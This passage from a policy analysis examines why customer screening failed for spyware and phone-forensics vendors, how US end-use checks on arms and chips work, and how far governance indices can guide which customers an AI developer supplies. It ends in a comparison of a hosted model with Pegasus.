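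Nexa then joined Intellexa, an alliance of surveillance companies that sold the Predator spyware. *Markets matter* (Messieh, 2024) calls it a complex web of holding companies and vendors. Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, a former Israeli intelligence officer, first worked from Cyprus. After he showed a surveillance van to a Forbes reporter in 2019, Cypriot police seized the van and opened an investigation, and the business moved to Athens. Other companies in the group were registered in Ireland, Hungary and North Macedonia. Israel's shortened list of approved countries did little to restrict a business selling from Greece.

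Greek officials licensed at least one sale, to Madagascar. In 2022 researchers found traces of Predator on the phones of a Greek financial journalist and an opposition leader. The Greek government admitted that its intelligence service had tapped the opposition leader's phone by ordinary means, but denied ever using Predator. A senior prosecutor cleared the state agencies in 2024. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted Dilian and three others of offences including breaching the secrecy of communications, and suspended their sentences pending appeal. Dilian denies wrongdoing. Amnesty International has published leaked material suggesting that Intellexa's staff could connect remotely to some customers' systems. Polish experts suspect something similar of NSO.

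Sanctions have not solved the problem either. The United States sanctioned Dilian and several associates in 2024 but had lifted the sanctions on some of the executives by the start of 2026, according to *Spyware firm NSO's chief steps down as U.S. lifts sanctions* (2026).

These structures are common in the industry. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) maps 435 linked people and companies in 42 countries. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group in Lebanon, traced NSO through at least five layers of holding companies and argues that vendors deliberately hide their identity and clients. Holding companies can also have ordinary tax and investment purposes, but they make it hard for a licensing officer to work out who is selling and from where.

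### Cellebrite's withdrawals

Cellebrite, another Israeli company, makes tools that police use to unlock phones in their possession and copy the contents. Unlike the spyware makers, it has repeatedly announced that it was leaving particular countries. Each time, someone outside the company had first drawn attention to the customer:

- **Hong Kong and China, 2020.** Court records showed that Hong Kong police had used the tools on the phones of pro-democracy activists.
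- **Russia and Belarus, 2021.** Israeli human rights lawyers and reporters described their use against opposition figures.
- **Bangladesh, 2021.** Al Jazeera reported a sale to an agency whose paramilitary unit stood accused of killings and disappearances.
- **Serbia, 2025.** Amnesty International found that police had unlocked the phones of journalists and activists with Cellebrite's tools and then installed spyware called NoviSpy.

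Cellebrite says that it sells for lawful investigations, has an ethics committee and stops serving customers who break its terms. Its withdrawals from Belarus and Russia show that it was willing to give up business, but it had accepted customers there even though political conditions in both countries were well known. In Serbia, it acted against the particular agencies at fault about two months after Amnesty's report.

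The practice continued after the withdrawal. Starks reports that Amnesty confirmed two more NoviSpy infections in 2026, one of them after authorities had taken a student's phone during questioning. It is unclear how they got into the phone. They may have used a competitor's product, an old copy of Cellebrite's, or the passcode.

### The causes of failure

These cases are a biased sample. When a company refuses a bad customer, researchers have no infected phone to find, so known scandals can't show how often screening worked. They are better evidence of how it fails. The table lists the clearest case for each cause, with a discussion of whether assessing the buyer's country more carefully would have helped.

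| Cause | Clearest case | Would a better country assessment have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing officials wanted good relations with the buyer | Israel and Saudi Arabia | No. The officials knew the country's record |
| The seller gained by keeping the customer | Hacking Team and Ethiopia | Hardly. Managers had already read the reports of abuse |
| One licence covered many buyers | Hacking Team's global licence | Only if officials had repeated it for each buyer |
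| The seller kept its customers' names secret | NSO, which will not confirm to victims who its customers are | No. Victims could not complain to the right people |
| An agency in an accepted democracy abused the tool | Poland | Only if it had covered the agency and who could stop it |
| The business sold from another country | Intellexa's move from Cyprus to Greece | No. A different government was now deciding |
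| Outsiders found the abuse first | NSO and Cellebrite | No. The seller needed a way to detect misuse after the sale |

The companies can fairly reply to the fourth cause that a drug gang could change its phones if it learned which police force had bought Pegasus, and NSO says its customers insist on confidentiality. But police need to protect their methods and the names of their targets far more than the fact that they own the product. An independent body could also receive the customer list in confidence, so that someone other than the seller could match a victim to a buyer.

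Country assessments could have prevented some of these sales. Sudan, Ethiopia, Gaddafi's Libya and Egypt after the coup would have scored badly on almost any index of political freedom, and a seller that followed such an index would have refused all four. Sellers who wanted the business went ahead anyway. Poland was a harder case, because a seller could have applied Poland's score honestly, approved the sale and still supplied an agency that spied on the opposition during an election.

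## What can a check after delivery establish?

In the spyware cases, sellers mostly learned of abuse from victims and researchers. A government that licenses exports can also send officials to check on buyers. In some of the best-documented programmes, US officials visit foreign buyers to find out whether an item arrived, who has it and whether they are using it as promised.

### From selection to verdict

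The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security checks dual-use goods, including advanced AI chips. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examined checks related to Russia and Belarus, divides the work into five steps:

1. An analyst searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, buyers or destinations, and proposes a check.
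2. The analyst notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and officials arrange the visit with the US embassy.
3. An export control officer visits the buyer, looks for the goods and collects evidence, such as photographs and shipping papers.
4. The officer recommends a rating and a supervisor decides it. "Favourable" means that the buyer is complying with the licence and the regulations, and "unfavourable" that there are signs of a violation, such as diversion. "Unverified" means that the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or could not be found.
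5. After a bad result, the analyst puts the buyer on an internal watch list, so that officials look harder at any later licence application. An unfavourable rating should also lead to an investigation, and an unverified one may lead to a place on the public Unverified List.

Officials can make a pre-licence check before they approve a sale, or a post-shipment verification once the goods have arrived. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, only 54 of them before shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. If an officer finds an empty office before shipment, the bureau can refuse the licence, but once the goods have gone it can only make the next purchase harder.

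American officers have no legal power to enter a factory in another country, so they depend on the host government's consent. In China they arrange visits through the commerce ministry. In October 2022 the U.S. Commerce Department announced that if a government blocked a check for 60 days, the department would begin putting the company on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days would begin moving it to the Entity List. This policy can punish a company for its government's decision, but it also gives the company a reason to lobby its government to allow the visit.

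Exporters can't use licence exceptions to supply a company on the Unverified List, and they need a signed statement from it before making sales that don't need a licence. The Entity List is harsher, because exporters generally need a licence to supply a listed company with anything covered by US export rules, and officials usually refuse it.

### Three American programmes

The State Department's Blue Lantern programme checks weapons and military equipment that companies sell abroad under the department's licences. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme monitors what the US government itself transfers to foreign forces. The figures below for both programmes come mainly from a summary of State's latest report by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg and from *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

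| | Commerce | Blue Lantern | Golden Sentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks | 1,840 completed in fiscal 2025 | Over 390 begun and 350 closed in fiscal 2025 | At least one routine check a quarter by each military cooperation office, plus yearly inventories of sensitive weapons |
| Bad results | 6% unfavourable and 14% unverified in checks related to Russia and Belarus, fiscal 2022–23 | 27% unfavourable | No comparable rating; 158 possible violations on file in February 2025 |
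| Staff abroad | 11 officers in October 2024 | Embassy staff, alongside other duties | Military cooperation offices at embassies |
| Share covered | About 1 in 10,000 exports to China and Hong Kong, fiscal 2024 | Probably 2% of licence applications or less | All sensitive weapons, in principle |

The two programmes' rates of bad results are hard to compare. Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, whereas Commerce would normally call it unverified. Commerce's unfavourable and unverified results together come to nearly 20%. Both programmes also choose cases that already look suspicious, so a high rate may mean that buyers are dishonest or that analysts are good at choosing cases.

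Blue Lantern's regional rates are even less useful for judging a country. The share of unfavourable results in South and Central Asia rose from 17% to 50% in a year, while in sub-Saharan Africa it fell from 40% to 10%. Only about 4% of new checks, roughly 16 cases, were in South and Central Asia, so a few bad buyers could account for most of the rise.

The Bureau of Industry and Security objects to comparing its checks with all American exports, because other agencies control some exports and many more, such as farm goods, need no inspection. That is a fair criticism of the 1 in 10,000 figure, but the bureau also rejected its auditors' recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that a fixed number would push officers to hurry.

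Officers already seem busy, since the bureau credits 88% of the year's checks to staff stationed abroad. If a dozen officers did all of these, each completed about 135, besides training foreign companies and dealing with host governments. Axios (2025) reported a plan to raise the number of officers from 12 to 30, and according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the bureau has since requested 40 more in its 2027 budget request.

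GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that 26 of the 36 countries where the government sees a high risk of firearms diversion or misuse lay outside any officer's territory. Visiting agents and diplomats do the checks there, and some of the diplomats work for the agency that promotes American exports. A diplomat from that agency might introduce a gun maker to a foreign distributor and later have to inspect that distributor.

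### What happens to a bad result

The Commerce Department's auditors found weaknesses even before an officer leaves for a visit. Analysts searched millions of records by hand to choose shipments to check, and most did not mention using the official targeting criteria. One analyst looked for transactions a year old, while another looked for transactions up to five years old. The case files for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined lacked supporting documents.

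The follow-up was worse. Of 94 unverified checks, 15 never led to an entry on the watch list, and 19 led to one only after the auditors asked. The slowest entry took nearly two years. The bureau put the parties to only eight of the 94 checks on the public Unverified List. One officer found that a company had no premises in Hong Kong, where it had supposedly received the goods, and recommended listing it, but nobody put its name forward.

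The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) covered 642 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. The bureau's records listed 99 of them as open, and managers learned from the auditors that 23 of those had never been carried out. The missed checks concerned goods worth about $1.75 million. The more serious failing is that 13 of the other open checks had bad results, but the bureau had not put the buyers on the watch list, so officials handling their next applications had no warning. The bureau accepted the recommendations and has promised closer supervision.

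The State Department also has trouble investigating the possible violations that Golden Sentry staff report. GAO found that 23 of 53 open cases were more than three years old. One concerned a US military vehicle that had allegedly reached a terrorist organisation, and the official responsible did not remember the case. State had also closed a case about an anti-tank missile in an adversary's hands, although the official responsible said he had not investigated it.

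### Finding an item and learning how it is used

GAO concluded in 2022 that the Defense Department had not designed its Golden Sentry programme to detect whether foreign forces use American equipment for unauthorised purposes. The programme mainly checks for lost, insecure or transferred equipment. In response, the department said in 2024 that it was working with the State Department on a study of the programme.

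A visit can sometimes reveal how equipment is being used. One American official noticed markings on vehicles that suggested the recipient had passed the vehicles to an unauthorised unit. A half-finished part in a machine tool may show what the tool is used to make. But an officer who finds a telephone interception system locked in a police server room learns almost nothing about whose calls the police intercept. The check could well end with a favourable rating, because the system is in the right place and the right agency has it.

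Even an officer who learned how the police used the system would need a rule to compare that use with. American arms law allows governments to receive weapons for internal security, and repressive governments usually describe what they do as internal security. In one case, officials suspected that a recipient was using an aircraft for an unauthorised purpose, but the State Department found no violation because the sales agreement had not clearly limited the aircraft's use.

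To detect abuse, the government relies heavily on other sources. The Defense Department learned of twelve of the possible violations in its records from news reports or social media. In 2023 the State Department set up a separate procedure for reports that a foreign force may have harmed civilians with American weapons. Officials establish whether an American weapon was involved, look for possible violations of the sales terms and decide how to respond. Because the procedure begins with a report, it depends on someone surviving, witnessing or documenting an attack and being able to tell others.

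Blue Lantern's results also mostly concern the buyer's reliability. The leading causes of unfavourable findings in 2025 were refusal to cooperate, derogatory information about the buyer, failure to confirm that goods had been ordered or received, failure to confirm that the buyer existed, and poor storage. Derogatory information could include human rights abuses, but the other four causes are unrelated to them.

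### Advanced chips as a test

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been diverted, although they should be well suited to checks after delivery. They are expensive physical objects with serial numbers, and large buyers keep them in data centres. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

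Prosecutions give a firmer idea of the scale of individual schemes. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with conspiring to send China $2.5 billion worth of servers through companies in Southeast Asia. Burga, in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, values Nvidia's H100 chip at about $25,000. At that price the servers could have held at most 100,000 chips, and the real number would be lower because servers contain other parts and newer chips cost more. The charges are still allegations, but if they are true, one scheme moved a quantity comparable with the think tank's estimate for a whole year.

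Prosecutors have brought other chip cases in Texas and Florida. The Commerce Department's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), cited them to Congress as evidence of his office's effectiveness, but did not say in his written testimony whether an end-use check led to any of them. The cases show that investigators can catch smugglers, but not that routine visits find missing chips.

The allegations about Megaspeed, a data centre company, are less settled. Johnson reports that a businesswoman at the company helped broker $12 billion in chip deals with Nvidia, that some of the chips may have gone to China, and that US policymakers are scrutinising her as a potential Chinese government asset. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into the company and found no evidence of diversion. Neither suspicion has been proved in public.

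Even a perfect count of a data centre's chips would not show who was renting them. The November 2026 chip rule is meant to address this.

Counting chips is harder inside China, where the United States now allows some sales of Nvidia's H200. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, warn that buyers can redirect chips after import, that shell companies can hide the real user, and that Chinese policy deliberately blurs the line between civilian and military work. An officer may confirm that a commercial cloud company has the chips it bought without learning that one of its customers works for the army.

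### Chips that report their own location

Some researchers want to use chips to do part of the officer's job. A trusted server sends a message to the chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. Using servers in several places can narrow down the chip's location.

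Burga estimates that location checks can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles, using features that advanced chips already have. That is precise enough to tell Texas from China, but perhaps not Hanoi from the nearest Chinese province. An owner can easily disconnect a chip, but officials would then know which chips had stopped reporting. Burga thinks that faking locations on a large scale would be very difficult, though he would not rely on the checks for exports to China or Russia, whose governments have the means to defeat them.

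Burga's proposal uses easier export terms as an incentive. Under the diffusion rule, a company in a middle-tier country could have received the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga would have cut that limit to 200 for ordinary chips and kept the higher limit for chips with approved security features. The government could still attach the same incentive to another rule.

Tang and Tran, reporting discussions among specialists, treat location signals as a way to decide where to send scarce inspectors. A chip that stops sending signals or turns up in an unexpected country deserves a visit. Nvidia already has software that can indicate which country some of its newest chips are operating in. The company stresses that the software can't disable a chip, so officials would get a warning but not the remote shutdown that NSO had.

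Finding out what a chip is doing requires far more intrusive monitoring than checking its location. Tang and Tran note that a customer can split a large job among many accounts, and that detecting this may mean comparing the behaviour of many innocent users. Location checks avoid most of this intrusion because they reveal little.

### What makes a check informative

A check after delivery works best when there are physical objects to count. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency requires inventories by serial number for the most sensitive weapons, and inspections of the buildings where they are stored. One American official described looking at the seals on missile containers and examining the missile itself if a seal was broken. If a weapon on the list is missing, something has clearly gone wrong. These methods are much less useful for model weights, because a customer can copy them and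 leave the original in place.

The inspector also needs physical access. Defense News (2025) reports that in November 2024 the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the sensitive items it was supposed to monitor closely in Israel, down from 69% before the war in Gaza. Investigators blamed staff shortages and wartime conditions. Without the missing records, the Pentagon could not rule out misuse or diversion, though the gaps don't show that either occurred. For a model that stays on a developer's servers, the developer's logs might provide some evidence without a visit.

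A cooperative host can make up for poor access, but the evidence is weaker. In Ukraine, the share of sensitive items with overdue inventories fell from 60% in June 2023 to 12% in May 2024, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2024). This was partly because Ukrainian forces counted weapons and reported the results themselves. Their reports are probably useful because Ukraine has a strong interest in keeping American supplies, but a government that had resold its missiles could submit false reports.

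Governments also cooperate more under pressure. The bureau made 62 post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong in fiscal 2022. Early in fiscal 2023, the department threatened to list companies whose governments blocked visits, and the bureau made 238 checks that year. China also lifted its Covid restrictions that year, which must have made travel easier, so the threat can't explain the whole increase.

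Lastly, a bad result must have consequences for the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from about $16 million in 2024. Peters still calls the maximum civil fine too low to deter. The maximum is twice the value of the illegal sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. Twice the value of a billion-dollar sale is already a very large sum, so raising the fixed amount would mainly matter for small deals. A fine of any size is of little use against a foreign shell company with no assets.

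Such a buyer has more to fear from losing its supply, so the Entity List is the more useful threat. In a July 2026 letter on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, wrote that the bureau had not added anyone to the list since October 9, 2025. She cited reports that it had declined to add more than 100 companies flagged as security risks. Warren is a political opponent of the administration, and the reports rely on unnamed sources, but the gap in additions is public record. The bureau's report counts 142 additions in 2025, which is consistent with a halt that autumn.

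Arms sales raise the same difficulty, because a government that expects its next order to be approved has little reason to worry about what an inspector finds. The State Department once paused security assistance to a partner that had made an unauthorised transfer. But GAO found that American officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to 12 partners while possible violations by those partners were under investigation.

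## Can a country's governance be measured well enough to decide access?

American inspectors need a foreign government's consent to visit a buyer, but anyone can look up a governance index, which rates countries numerically. NSO combined nine such indices into its country score, and an AI developer could copy that method at almost no cost. The indices contain information about states, but much less about the particular people who would use a model.

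### How researchers build the indices

Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, asks experts on each country several hundred specific questions, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. Five or more experts typically answer each question. V-Dem combines the answers into indices from 0 to 1 and publishes a range of uncertainty around each score. The 2026 release covers 179 countries as of December 31, 2025.

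Freedom House, an American non-profit, relies on a smaller group. Its *Freedom in the World 2026 Methodology Questions* (2026) reports 134 analysts and 28 advisers. The analysts draft scores of up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties, the advisers review them, and Freedom House's staff make the final decision. The organisation publishes a single figure for each country, with no margin of error.

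The World Justice Project, another non-profit, also surveys ordinary people. Its Rule of Law Index draws on more than 215,000 household surveys and 4,100 expert surveys in 143 countries and jurisdictions. According to the *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025), pollsters question about 1,000 people in most places, which gives a margin of error of about three percentage points on any one question. The project used to poll only the three largest cities in each place, but it has now run nationally representative polls in 115 places. People may not tell a pollster the truth about the police if they think the police will hear of it, a problem that affects experts less.

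The World Bank runs no surveys of its own for its Worldwide Governance Indicators. Jiang, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*, explain how the bank combines 35 existing sources into six scores for each of more than 200 economies. One score covers the rule of law. Another, Voice and Accountability, covers elections, media freedom and oversight of the government. The bank treats each source's rating as the country's true level plus an error, and gives more weight to sources with smaller errors. If true levels vary between countries with a standard deviation of 1, and source *k* has a typical error of σₖ, the standard deviation of the combined estimate is:

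1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σₖ²)

Ten sources with a typical error of 1 would reduce the estimate's standard deviation to about 0.30. The bank publishes a 90% interval, which extends 1.64 standard deviations on either side of the estimate.

The formula assumes that the sources make independent errors. If ten teams of experts read the same newspapers and make the same mistake, together they give no more information than one team, and the real figure is about 0.71. Kaufmann and Kraay's earlier account of the method, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2024), examines the effect of such correlated errors. The World Bank's 35 sources also include V-Dem, Freedom House and the World Justice Project, so a developer that averages all four indices counts some judgements twice. NSO probably counted some judgements twice, since it used both the World Bank and Freedom House.

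### Disagreement and delay

Careful researchers can grade the same country quite differently. V-Dem classes Georgia as an electoral autocracy, meaning a state whose multiparty elections are not free and fair enough to count as democratic, while Freedom House rates it "partly free" (JAMnews, *Armenia and Georgia rated 'partly free' in updated Freedom House report*). Singapore comes 87th on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, but the World Justice Project has regularly put it in the top twenty for the rule of law. The Singapore ratings don't really conflict, because V-Dem gives much weight to free elections and free speech, and the World Justice Project gives more to honest officials and working courts. The World Justice Project's ranking is more useful to a developer that wants to know whether it could enforce a contract, and V-Dem's is more useful to one that fears the state will hunt dissidents.

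The publishers also chose their questions for their own purposes. In its 2025 revision, the World Bank's team removed 27 political indicators that it considered too weakly linked to economic development. It found, for example, that the evidence linking development to the right to associate and assemble peacefully was modest and depended on context. The removal barely changed the scores, but a developer worried about an interior ministry looking for protest organisers would care about that right more than almost any other.

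All the scores are somewhat out of date. In December 2026 the newest figures from V-Dem and Freedom House describe 2025, and Our World in Data's *Liberal democracy index* (2026) gives March 2027 as the expected date of the next V-Dem update. V-Dem's experts rescore questions about elections only in election years. In mid-2026 the World Bank's newest scores were still for 2024, and some of their inputs were older, because the bank reuses a source's last observation until new data appear. The World Justice Project is more current, and LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026) reported results from its 2026 index in early November.

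### Expert judgement and its critics

Experts who rate countries' governance may be too pessimistic, or too lenient toward countries they favor. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Little and Meng argued that countable facts, such as how often governments lose elections, show little worldwide decline in democracy over the past decade. They suggested that experts might have become more pessimistic while the countries they rate changed less. Defenders of expert ratings reply that a modern autocrat can keep holding elections while taking over the courts and the press, and that counting election results can't measure this.

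V-Dem's leaders disagree about how to interpret its data. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy Report 2026* that almost all the democratic gains since the 1970s have gone. In a commentary in the same report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand behind the data but find some of the conclusions overstated. They point out that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in their Liberal Democracy Index scores between 2024 and 2025. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) titled its *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) "Democracy stabilises after eight years of decline".

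General pessimism matters less when a developer compares two countries in the same year, because it lowers both scores. It matters more if the developer uses a fixed cut-off or follows one country over time. Favouritism would distort even same-year comparisons. The political scientist Nils Steiner tested whether Freedom House rated US allies too generously, and found strong evidence for the years before 1988 but much weaker evidence since. Freedom House now produces the report without government money, but an American developer still has reason to check an ally's rating against a second index, because the developer may share the bias.

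### A cut-off that runs through Malaysia

A developer might decide to supply only democracies. Nord and colleagues draw the line between autocracy and democracy at 0.5 on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, with some added conditions about the elections themselves. Malaysia scores 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.059, which gives a likely range of about 0.44 to 0.56 and a 95% range of roughly 0.38 to 0.62. Nord and colleagues class Malaysia as a democracy, but going by the score alone, it is about equally likely to be on either side of the line.

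Three other countries have the same electoral score and standard deviation as Malaysia, and two of them fall on the other side of the line. The last column shows V-Dem's separate index for courts, the legislature's checks on the government, and civil liberties.

| Country | Electoral score | Likely range | Category in the report | Checks and liberties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | Democracy | 0.64 |
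| Nigeria | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | Democracy | 0.54 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | Autocracy | 0.62 |
| Zambia | 0.50 | 0.44–0.56 | Autocracy | 0.71 |
| Singapore | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 | Autocracy | 0.77 |
| Jordan | 0.28 | 0.26–0.30 | Autocracy | 0.76 |
| United States | 0.74 | 0.69–0.79 | Democracy | 0.75 |

Nord and colleagues count 21 such "grey zone" countries, so the number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The four principal investigators call the breakpoints between categories arbitrary. The World Bank's scores have the same weakness. Its 90% intervals for the rule of law separate 69% of country pairs, so a developer can't reliably tell apart the countries in the other 31%.

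The last column is closer to what a developer needs, because it concerns who can stop an official from misusing a model. It separates Zambia from Nigeria, which the electoral score does not, but it also puts Jordan slightly above the United States. Researchers reported in 2024 that Pegasus spyware had turned up on the phones of about 35 journalists, lawyers and activists in Jordan. Even a well-chosen national score can therefore look reassuring in a place where someone is spying on the press.

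### The Millennium Challenge Corporation's scorecard

The US government has used governance indices as an entry test for more than twenty years. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), an American aid agency, gives large grants to poorer countries that score relatively well on governance. It grades each candidate every year on a scorecard of indicators from outside bodies. The Center for Global Development's *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* describes the old pass rule, which required a country to pass at least half the indicators, including control of corruption and either political rights or civil liberties.

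Development experts objected for years that the Millennium Challenge Corporation relied too heavily on one corruption score, which was based on imprecise data about people's perceptions. For fiscal year 2026, the agency let countries pass on either corruption or a new measure of government accountability. It also added a compulsory test of personal freedom, which draws on the World Bank's Voice and Accountability score. Devex's *Millennium Challenge Corporation changes country selection criteria* describes the changes as loosening the criteria overall, notably on corruption. An agency that chooses the indicators can change which countries pass, even if independent bodies produce every score.

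Passing the scorecard does not guarantee a grant. The Millennium Challenge Corporation (2025) explains that its board compares countries with others of similar income and also considers information from outside the scorecard. The vast majority of the countries it has chosen did pass. Comparing countries with their peers suits an agency that has to spend its aid budget on someone, but it would work badly for a model developer, because a country could qualify by being less repressive than other equally poor countries.

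The US Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC) has long claimed an "MCC effect", meaning that governments reform in the hope of a grant. Doug Johnson and Tristan Zajonc found in 2006 that potential recipients improved on 25% more indicators after the agency's creation than a comparison group did. In *Does conditionality work?* (2012), Öhler, Nunnenkamp and Dreher found a strong response on corruption just after the MCC was announced, which weakened as governments became less sure when the money would come and how much they would get. An AI developer should expect a smaller effect, because access to a model is worth far less to a government than grants of hundreds of millions of dollars, and a ministry refused by one company can often go to another.

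### Leahy vetting

A national governance score gives a country's hospitals and its interior ministry the same rating, but the United States judges foreign security forces unit by unit when it gives military aid. The Leahy laws, proposed in the 1990s, bar it from assisting a unit if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture or extrajudicial killing. The unit can become eligible again if its government brings those responsible to justice. Embassy staff and officials in Washington check names against their records and published reports before training or aid begins.

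This test is based on whether anyone punishes abuse, which national scores measure only loosely. It also lets Washington refuse one brigade and train another in the same army. But it works only if someone has documented the abuse and identified the unit, and a newly formed unit has no record. In 2011 the State Department vetted about 200,000 people and units and refused about 1% of them. The low rate could mean that embassies rarely propose bad units, or rarely hear about what units have done.

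GAO found in 2016 that American officials had completed only some of the required vetting before they trained or equipped Egyptian forces, and that the State Department had no specific procedures for vetting the units that received equipment. The Fellowship of Reconciliation, an American peace group, found that Colombian army brigades with more US support were also linked to more killings of civilians. That doesn't prove the aid caused the killings or vetting failed, since the US sent its aid where the fighting was.

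Politics affects vetting too. In April 2024 the State Department said that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza, and that four had since taken adequate corrective steps. In August it cleared the fifth, the Netzah Yehuda battalion. Charles Blaha, who used to run the office responsible for vetting, has argued that Israel benefits from a special process that other countries do not get. An AI developer would face similar pressure over a valuable customer, without embassies to collect information.

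### What a country flag does to 1,000 applicants

Even a fairly accurate country score produces many false alarms when few applicants intend any harm. In an invented example, 1,000 organisations apply for a model and 20 of them would misuse it. The developer flags every applicant from a low-scoring country, which catches 14 of the 20 but also 147 of the other 980.

| | Would misuse the model | Would not | Total |
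|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 147 | 161 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 833 | 839 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 161 flagged applicants, about 9%, would misuse the model. The flag is still informative, since that rate is more than four times the 2% among all applicants and about twelve times the rate among those not flagged. But if the developer refuses everyone it flags, it turns away more than ten honest applicants for each misuser it stops, and six misusers still get in. Refusing everyone flagged makes sense only if one case of misuse does more than ten times as much harm as one wrongful refusal. Misuse might do that much harm if the customer wants its own copy of the weights.

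The false alarms would also be concentrated in a few countries, where the 147 would include nearly every hospital, university and small business. These customers can do nothing to improve their score, and some of them are the ones a repressive government is most likely to target.

Using the flag to select organisations for closer review works better than refusing every organisation it picks out. Suppose that reviewers examine each of the 161 flagged organisations, reject 80% of the real misusers and wrongly reject 10% of the others. They would turn away about 11 misusers and 15 honest applicants. Wrongful refusals would fall from 147 to 15, but three more misusers would get in. In total, nine misusers would get through, including the six nobody reviewed, which is a reason to keep monitoring customers after approval.

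The result also depends heavily on who is applying. If all 1,000 applicants were police and intelligence agencies, and 200 of them would misuse the model, the same flag would catch 140 of those 200 (70%) and wrongly stop 120 of the other 800 (15%), so more than half of the flagged applicants would be misusers. A country score is therefore much better evidence about a security service than about a hospital. Nobody knows these two rates for any index, because no one has tracked a large group of approved customers to see which of them misused a model.

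### When a country declines after approval

Georgia received EU candidate status in December 2023, and a developer might reasonably have approved one of its ministries that month. In May 2024 parliament passed a law requiring groups with substantial foreign funding to register as serving a foreign power. In November the government suspended its accession talks, and police beat protesters and journalists in the weeks that followed. Georgia's score on V-Dem's electoral index fell a further 0.08 during 2025, to 0.40. V-Dem published that figure in March 2026, almost two years after the foreign funding law passed. bne IntelliNews' *Democratic decline deepens in Eastern Europe as global slide to autocracy accelerates* quotes V-Dem as saying that scores "plummeted in 2023–2025".

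A developer that reviewed its customers only when the indices came out would have acted very late, even though the news covered each of these events the day it happened. An annual score is still useful as a backstop. Only a handful of countries change significantly in a year, so a developer could look closely at each one.

The delay can also make a country look worse than it is. South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, and the country's V-Dem score for that year fell. By the time the score came out in March 2025, parliament had reversed the decree and impeached him. The constitutional court removed him in April. A rule that cut off Korean customers in March would have penalized a country whose institutions had just stopped an abuse of power. V-Dem recorded a significant improvement for 2025.

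A rule based on a specific event can trigger a faster response than one based on a score. American law, for example, cuts off much of the aid to a government after a military coup. But officials took more than two months to call the July 2023 takeover in Niger a coup. The delay gave them time to negotiate, but it left the rule unused when it was meant to apply.

### Rating the developer's own government

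The United States, home to several of the leading AI developers, had the largest fall of any country on V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index in 2025. Its score dropped from 0.75 to 0.57, with a likely range of 0.51 to 0.62, and it now ranks 51st of 179. V-Dem's records, which go back to 1789, show no larger one-year fall for the United States. The experts lowered their ratings mainly for Congress's oversight of the president, the rule of law and freedom of expression. Other indices are more favorable. The World Justice Project's *The United States Ranks 27 out of 143* (2025) also reports a lower score than the year before, but a much better ranking.

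On V-Dem's figures, all eighteen places that the diffusion rule favoured now score higher than the United States, which wrote the rule. Italy scores lowest of them at 0.64, and its uncertainty range overlaps the American one, so that difference may not be real. Denmark scores 0.88, and its gap with the United States is far too wide to be measurement error. A developer that had set its minimum score at 0.6 would have to refuse American agencies but could supply Ghana's.

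The comparison is useful even though an American developer has to obey American law, including orders like the one of June 2026, whatever the score. No law obliges Anthropic to relax its usage policy for a particular American agency, and the company makes that choice itself. The experts' pessimism is a better objection, and a reason not to treat 0.57 as exact. But the four principal investigators who find the report overstated also call the American decline the big story of the year.

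Foreign customers have their own reason to want the developer's home government rated on the same scale. A hospital in Lisbon that sends patient records to a server in Virginia relies on American courts to limit what American agencies can demand from the developer. If the developer rates Portugal's government but not its own, the hospital learns nothing about the risk it is taking. A developer may still treat its home government differently, for legal reasons or out of loyalty, but it should state that reason rather than present the exception as a finding about governance.

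## What carries over to models used through an API?

Governance scores are weak evidence about any one customer, so much depends on what a developer can do after approving them. A developer that sells API access keeps running the model itself, whereas a company that exports telephone interception equipment may never see it again.

### A hosted model beside Pegasus

Pegasus is the closest comparison among surveillance products, because NSO kept some control over it after delivery.

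| | Pegasus | A model on the developer's own API |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the product | The customer operates it, though Polish investigators found that NSO controlled a key server | The developer or its cloud partner |
| Seeing the use | NSO reads the operators' log only with the customer's permission | Every prompt and reply passes through the developer's systems, which may store them |
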